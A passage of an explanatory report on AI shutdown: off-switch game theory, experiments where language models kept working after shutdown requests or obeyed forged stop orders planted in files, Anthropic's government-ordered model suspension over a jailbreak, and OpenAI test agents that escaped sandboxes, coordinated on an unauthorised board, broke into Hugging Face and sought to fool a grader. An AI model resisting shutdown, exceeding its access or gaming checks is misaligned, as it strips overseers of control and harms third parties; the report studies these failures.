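If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e for both good and bad actions, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, or 9 − 11e. This falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, about 18 per cent. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the lower the error rate at which acting without waiting becomes the better choice.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
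|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

Most of the loss comes from needless stops, which account for 9e of the 11e in the 10 per cent case. A human who missed every bad action but never stopped a good one would leave the robot no worse off for waiting, so the robot's reason to bypass the switch comes from overseers who stop it too often, not from inattentive ones.

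That is awkward for emergency shutdown, where most alarms are false. Suppose the human always follows the detector in the first section's example, which has a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, acting is worth 9.97 and waiting 9.89, so the robot acts. If a bad action is worth −200 instead of −20, acting is worth 9.79 and waiting 9.87, so the robot waits. An agent that understands how bad the worst case is will tolerate many false alarms.

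Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is then

σ² × S − |μ| × C

where C is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and S is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving an action rises with its value. Uncertainty and a discerning human favour waiting, and confidence counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds again that, with an imperfect human, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone.

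The robot should sometimes ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

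The human is also the robot's only source of information in the model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent with another source for the same information might prefer to disable its switch and consult that source before deciding.

### Errors in the agent itself

The result assumes that the agent's beliefs about U are sound, but people want an off switch mainly in case they have built the agent wrongly. If a programming error made the robot in the example count −20 as +20, it would rate the action as good in every case. Any chance that the human might stop it by mistake would then be enough to make it act without deferring to the human.

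*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar case, in which an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. In half of the cases with the error, the system scores a loss of 50 as a gain of 54 and goes ahead whatever the human orders. The human loses 2.5 on average from this and can never gain more than 2, so the system is not worth running. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it.

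Hard-coding obedience does help. The human can then earn 1 when the system is sound and lose nothing when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But the benefit disappears if the system can reach its goal without entering a state in which the button works. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is sound, and the human gains nothing. They could instead give it exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on, which is called utility indifference. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

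Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else even if the rest of the system is full of errors. ISO has a similar requirement for emergency stops on machines. The rest of the AI system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

The researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about imperfect agents. He argues that corrigibility tends to be self-correcting, so an agent that starts out roughly corrigible should become more so. *The Veto Variable* reports that no result yet settles the matter.

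### An agent that knows more than its overseer

Even a sound agent with a perfectly rational overseer may have reason not to wait if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

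| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. Both do better if the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 7/4, but the user then has no chance to stop the old code.

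If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. More communication does not always help, though. Garber and colleagues show that an agent loses nothing by deferring to a human who knows everything it knows, but that in intermediate cases, giving the human more information or allowing the two a limited exchange of messages sometimes means the agent defers less under the best strategy. An AI system that reads thousands of documents an hour will usually know things its overseer does not.

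### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad examines this version of the problem at length. In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it would choose it, whether or not it has feelings about it.

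Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. His six assumptions include that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and does not care about tampering with the button in itself, only about what follows. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. A useful agent can usually achieve more by staying on, so it will tend to resist shutdown.

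Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent order to stop is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes will mind defying them. This repeats the argument of the off-switch game and has the same weakness: it works for an agent that has learned roughly what people want, but the button matters most for one that hasn't. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of full alignment without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is plausible, but we can't tell from either theorem how likely it is.

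As a solution, Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent tries to use any run well, whether short or long, but does not prefer a long run to a short one. Building on this idea, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds where they could collect coins and press a button that postponed the end of the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

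Thorstad objects that the training makes agents collect less reward. If a short game offered 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100, while an evenly randomising agent would average 50.5. In real work, too, more time often allows an agent to do more good. The grid-world agents also still postponed the end of the game about half the time. The training removes a reason to resist shutdown, but in an emergency an overseer needs the agent to stop every time.

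### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have considered the opposite approach, in which shutdown is the agent's goal. Conitzer develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. The agent's main goal is to be off, and its second goal is the useful work. Its developers confine it behind two barriers. The inner one is just strong enough to hold a harmless system, and the outer one is as strong as they can make it. Between them is a shutdown button that works instantly. Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger. An agent that becomes dangerously capable breaks through the inner barrier, presses the button and stops.

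The main worry is that an agent that cannot reach the button may still be able to manipulate people into shutting it down, by deceiving or frightening them. Conitzer proposes designing the inner barrier so that any agent able to manipulate people could also get past it, for instance by solving puzzles about other people's thinking that are easier than fooling an operator. He accepts that designers may misjudge which is easier. An agent might also seek power to make sure that it stayed off, or reach the button only after years of service, when society depended on it and had no fallback.

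He offers an informal proof that the scheme would work if four things held:

- The designers have foreseen every dangerous capability.
- AI systems improve gradually enough to give warning.
- The agent does press the button when it can.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption, about people, is hard to rely on. After a shutdown, developers could strengthen the inner barrier and start again. Overseers who keep the decision for themselves may be just as reluctant to give up a useful system, and in July 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not.

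### Tests of whether models stop

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 trials.

According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when their instructions did not say how to respond to it. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else. *Existential Indifference* reports a rate as high as 97 per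 cent despite explicit instructions. Palisade varied both the placement and the wording of the instructions, which may explain the difference.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a stricter measure that counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
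|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, complied in all 500 trials as well.

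### Self-preservation or task-following?

Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish the user's task and could not tell which instruction took priority. Some may not have taken the shutdown seriously. In a third of the failures without advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team sees this behaviour more as a risk of accidents than as evidence that models pursue their own goals. It does not rule out a mild preference for survival, which the test is too noisy to measure.

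Palisade replied, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's stricter wording mostly reduced resistance without ending it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made the more basic objection that a model needs no survival instinct to work out that it must stay on to finish a task, which is exactly the reasoning that people who worry about shutdown have always predicted. At present, models give explicit instructions more weight, but developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful way of reaching a goal.

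The two sides largely agree about what happened in the test but disagree about what more capable models will do on longer tasks. Maths problems are poor evidence about that. Google DeepMind's results count against a strong drive to survive, since Gemini stopped every time, even when told a newer model would replace it.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such a drive indirectly. They asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the model facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Most models judged by their role rather than the objective merits in more than 40 per cent of cases. They exaggerated the trouble of switching when they faced replacement, and the bias persisted even when keeping the old model was a security risk. This is better evidence than the maths test that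 models are biased in their own favour. But these were written judgements in an assigned role, and a model may argue for its side because the role seems to call for it.

### Genuine and forged requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of models doing ordinary work, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of programming tasks. It ran 63,000 trials, covering seven current models and six wordings of the request. Each model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from its operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of benchmark tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers.

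The signature check made a large difference. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2. It includes a separate trial without the check, in which the researchers hid a fake stop order in files or data that the model read as part of its task.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a fake order (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
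| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the most likely to obey fake ones. Anyone who can plant a line of text in a file could halt such an agent, which matters if a hospital or a power company relies on it. A model that ignores unsigned requests can't be halted this way, but it may ignore its operator too. The condition of authority therefore applies to the agent as well, which needs some way to verify who is entitled to stop it.

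In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all the failures in these conversations, the model said that the task took priority. In more than half of the failures on the SWE-bench tasks, the model gave no explanation. After a warning that it had nearly used up its computing budget and an order to stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

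In all three settings, failures were rarest when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the task-following explanation, since cancelling the task removes the reason to continue but would not reassure a model that was trying to survive. The comparison is not exact, however, because that message, unlike the others, did not explicitly order the model to stop.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was 0.79 for the developer conversations, about the same as for a reference set of genuine use, and 0.95 or more for the benchmark tasks. The results from the developer conversations are therefore probably the most realistic. However, the researchers blocked the models' commands and recorded only whether each model agreed to stop.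 They did not test whether a model would try to prevent a request to stop from being sent, and a model that talked its operator out of sending the request would have scored as fully compliant.

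## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: a deployed AI model switched off by government order

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreigners, and Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Customers reached the models over the internet, so Anthropic only had to block their requests, whether or not the models would have complied with an instruction to stop.

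The shutdown took less than five hours and older Claude models stayed available as a substitute, so it did well on speed and fallback. It did much worse on detection and authority, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was a serious danger, and lawyers doubted that export law allowed the order.

### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates that model above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

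Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its release. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that other companies' leading models worried him too.

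| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Both models are offline everywhere |
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington, without agreement |
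| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows more than 100 US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter did not mention switching anything off. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes its central demand. Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located. A global shutdown followed in four steps:

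1. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a bank in Paris, and it covered some of Anthropic's own employees.
2. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that people sign up for such a service with an e-mail address, that the form does not ask for nationality, and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software.
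3. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check.
4. Blocking every customer was the only way to be sure of blocking every foreign one.

On the ladder of control capabilities, the order called for isolation but resulted in a shutdown. An operator can isolate part of a system only if its records distinguish that part from the rest. Anthropic could have separated customers by product or account, but it had no data on their citizenship.

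However, the officials involved probably did not mind this result. Earlier that day they had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and withdrawal would have affected Americans too.

### The government's account

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said that officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix this or take the model down, and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon must be serious,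 and noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. They left other companies' models alone because they thought none had reached Mythos's level. The news site Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

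The two sides already distrusted each other. In the spring the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

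### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says that Lutnick gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model, with no earlier warning.

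Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, though Anthropic had not mentioned this in its first statement. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

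CEPA, a think tank on European policy, reports that the security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper behind the dispute and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic gave her the paper and also ran the comparison tests itself, but the test results are specific enough for others to check, whereas the government has published no technical findings. The results are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. The government's real fear may have been that the same wording could get the model to do something harder, and the results are weaker evidence against that.

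The Mozilla executive Krikorian argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts of the afternoon cannot both be true, but they may conflict less than that. Anthropic took about two weeks to produce a repair, so it could not have fixed the flaw within 90 minutes, and it evidently declined to take the model down voluntarily. Officials could honestly describe this as a refusal, and Anthropic as an ultimatum. The accounts still contradict each other on how much warning officials gave, and no public record settles that.

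### Export control as a kill switch

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover technical information as well as goods. They also let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence, effective immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

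The letter is convenient in an emergency because it requires no hearing or published reasons. But ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models and, according to the R Street Institute, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model has received an export. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a model's answer to a question counts as a release. The user receives only text, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and has said that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the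 House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations exclude that version from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country.

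Lutnick also relied on a provision about military intelligence in listed countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to all foreigners and identified no military use. The other main provision he used allows interim controls on emerging technology. Congressman Sam Liccardo and three colleagues asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had first consulted other agencies and the public, as the law requires.

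Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's case, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, which the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

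Anthropic nevertheless obeyed within hours. It might have won in court, but if it had kept the models running and lost, it would have faced the penalties. "People get put in prison immediately for that," Trump told Axios (2026). A government can stop a company's model quickly even when its legal authority is doubtful, because a company that disobeys risks punishment if the order turns out to be valid. An equally doubtful order would do little to stop a developer abroad, or one that did not fear prosecution.

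Restoring access was more complicated than cutting it off. The Commerce Department had about a day to prepare, whereas the Swiss authorities had spent more than half a year preparing to close Credit Suisse, including planning what would happen on the Monday morning. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but said the restriction would last until further notice. Liccardo and his colleagues had to ask what criteria the department would use to restore access and who would decide. Laws proposed since then, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, partly aim to set such rules in advance.

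### Who lost access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably includes everyone with access, and far fewer people could have come to rely on it in three days. The total cost of the shutdown is unknown.

Companies that resold access also had to cut it off. GitHub removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on the same day (GitHub, 2026). Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms also lost the model, and got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers.

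The harm to a business depended on how heavily it relied on one model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns that a company may not know it depends on a model, because its software may call the model indirectly or switch to the newest version automatically. Before moving to another model, the company may also have to repeat its tests and check what it has promised its customers about their data.

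Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, claimed the most serious damage. Its software developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company asking a court for urgent relief has a strong incentive to describe the harm this way, and Legion had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. Its argument that it could not make up lost time against its competitors is more plausible, but American competitors had also lost access to the model.

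Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could find them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the supporters. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, since other leading models had the same weakness.

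Krikorian gives some idea of what such models can do for defenders. The Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier version, Mythos Preview. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws, or 6 per cent, had been repaired. Many projects were therefore limited by a shortage of people to make repairs, and 18 days without new discoveries may have delayed them little. The loss was greater for teams that were using the model to write and check repairs.

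Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, possibly including some who could have helped fix the jailbreak. The Commerce Department let them use Mythos 5 again on 26 June.

Allied governments received no special treatment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while evaluating them. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

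Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum intended to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American national security staff relied. His government then made Anthropic disable one on which allies relied. Politicians in France and Britain took the order as a reason for their countries to build their own models. The University of Surrey suggests that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access with the American government, since a commercial contract would not protect them against such an order.

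### The models that stayed on

Most customers could keep working because the order covered only two products. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available, and a customer could often switch by changing the model's name in a settings file. Competitors' models were available too.

The older models were a good fallback partly because the shutdown came early. Anthropic's public customers had been using them until 9 June, so most lost an improvement rather than something their work depended on. A year later, customers might have redesigned their work around tasks that only Fable 5 could do, and Anthropic might have retired Opus 4.8. Stopping a model tends to be more disruptive the longer people have had to adapt to it, so a government that wants to be able to stop one should look for faults early.

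### The terms of restoration

Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, which exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic could enforce a list of organisations, unlike a rule about nationality. If the first letter had contained such a list, Mythos 5 would not have had to go offline for everyone. A list would not have solved the problem for Fable 5, because anybody could sign up to use that model.

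Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model was worse at coding after its return and would not answer basic questions about biology.

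Anthropic also made wider commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's account of the facts is correct. It would score higher on ease of use because it took no elaborate wording. An agreed scale would give officials the kind of threshold that Somani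 and colleagues found missing for loss of control, though the companies writing it may be tempted to make it lenient.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the position after the standoff as much the same as before the order, but with closer cooperation. Allies were not in quite the same position as before. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that the British institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing Mythos 5.

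### Did the stop reduce risk?

While the models were off, nobody could use them for an attack or distil them. There is no public evidence that anyone would otherwise have done so. Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from any reported jailbreak of Fable 5.

The order cut off every customer of two models but left models with similar abilities available elsewhere. Krikorian cites tests in which the British institute gave models a simulated multi-stage cyberattack to carry out. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, which stayed in use, completed it in two. Around the week of the ban, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released capable models that people can download and run themselves. Krikorian accepts that none of this proves other models are equal to Mythos, and thinks the order may have gained some time.

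The two sides' disagreement is about r in the rule from the first section, the share of the damage that stopping would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers could do $1 billion of damage with the help the jailbreak unlocked, and that the shutdown cost $50 million. If they could get that help only from Fable 5, r would be close to 1, and stopping would be worthwhile if the chance that the danger was real exceeded about 5 per cent. If they could get nine-tenths of it from other models, r would be 0.1 and the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. The government thought Mythos was unique and Anthropic thought the jailbreak exposed nothing unique, so both could have reasoned carefully and still disagreed about the shutdown.

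The strongest evidence about the safeguards would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the unit's researchers tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that Lutnick's order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary, from a post announcing that the dispute was over.

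The new classifier reduces one small risk, but Anthropic could have trained it while the model was running. Anthropic could also have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready, which would have removed Fable 5's main attraction for programmers but left it available for other work. The shutdown gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry and gave the government early access to future models. These may be its most lasting effects on safety, though the government could have sought early access through negotiation or legislation.

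### GPT-4o: a rollback and a reversal

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had an easier fault to deal with in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, praise bad ideas and encourage users' anger and doubts. By OpenAI's account, some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because other test results looked good. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

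OpenAI responded in stages, with a quick restriction and then a rollback. This caused very little disruption because millions of people had been using the earlier version a few days before, and OpenAI knew that version did not have the fault. At Knight Capital, by contrast, the earlier version of the software contained the fault. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5, so its customers had to switch to a different, weaker model.

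In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for commercial reasons, on the day it released GPT-5. Many users objected at once, even though OpenAI considered the new model better. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to its manner. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and the company did.

GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year, long enough for users to form habits that a more capable replacement could not satisfy. OpenAI could safely give in to their complaints because it had withdrawn the model for convenience. A company that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous would face the same complaints, and giving in would bring the danger back.

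## OpenAI's agents, 2026: a stop that was available and not used

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time. They ran on its own machines and served no customers, so stopping them would have done little more than delay the results. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June they traced a security alert to one of the tests and let it continue. They began stopping the tests 22 days later, on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

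The main source for these decisions is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from the investigation, so only OpenAI has described what its staff knew and when. Most of its account is unfavourable to the company, which makes it more believable.

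### The tests and the break-in

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a particular known flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. It left out the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the most the models could do. The agents shared one internal server, from which they could install software packages.

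In May, agents in earlier training runs had started leaving notes for each other on that server. One agent asked whether anybody had a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

Agents tended to turn to the board when they were stuck. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved, some of which are probably impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

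In the July tests, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, by METR's count. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents began taking data from Hugging Face's servers, and then ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part.

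The agents gained nothing by searching Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they searched the site mainly for clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have submitted the answers they already had.

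At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR thinks some outside process ended them but does not know what it was. If so, the shutdown that slowed the attack most may have been unrelated to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

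### What OpenAI's staff decided

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
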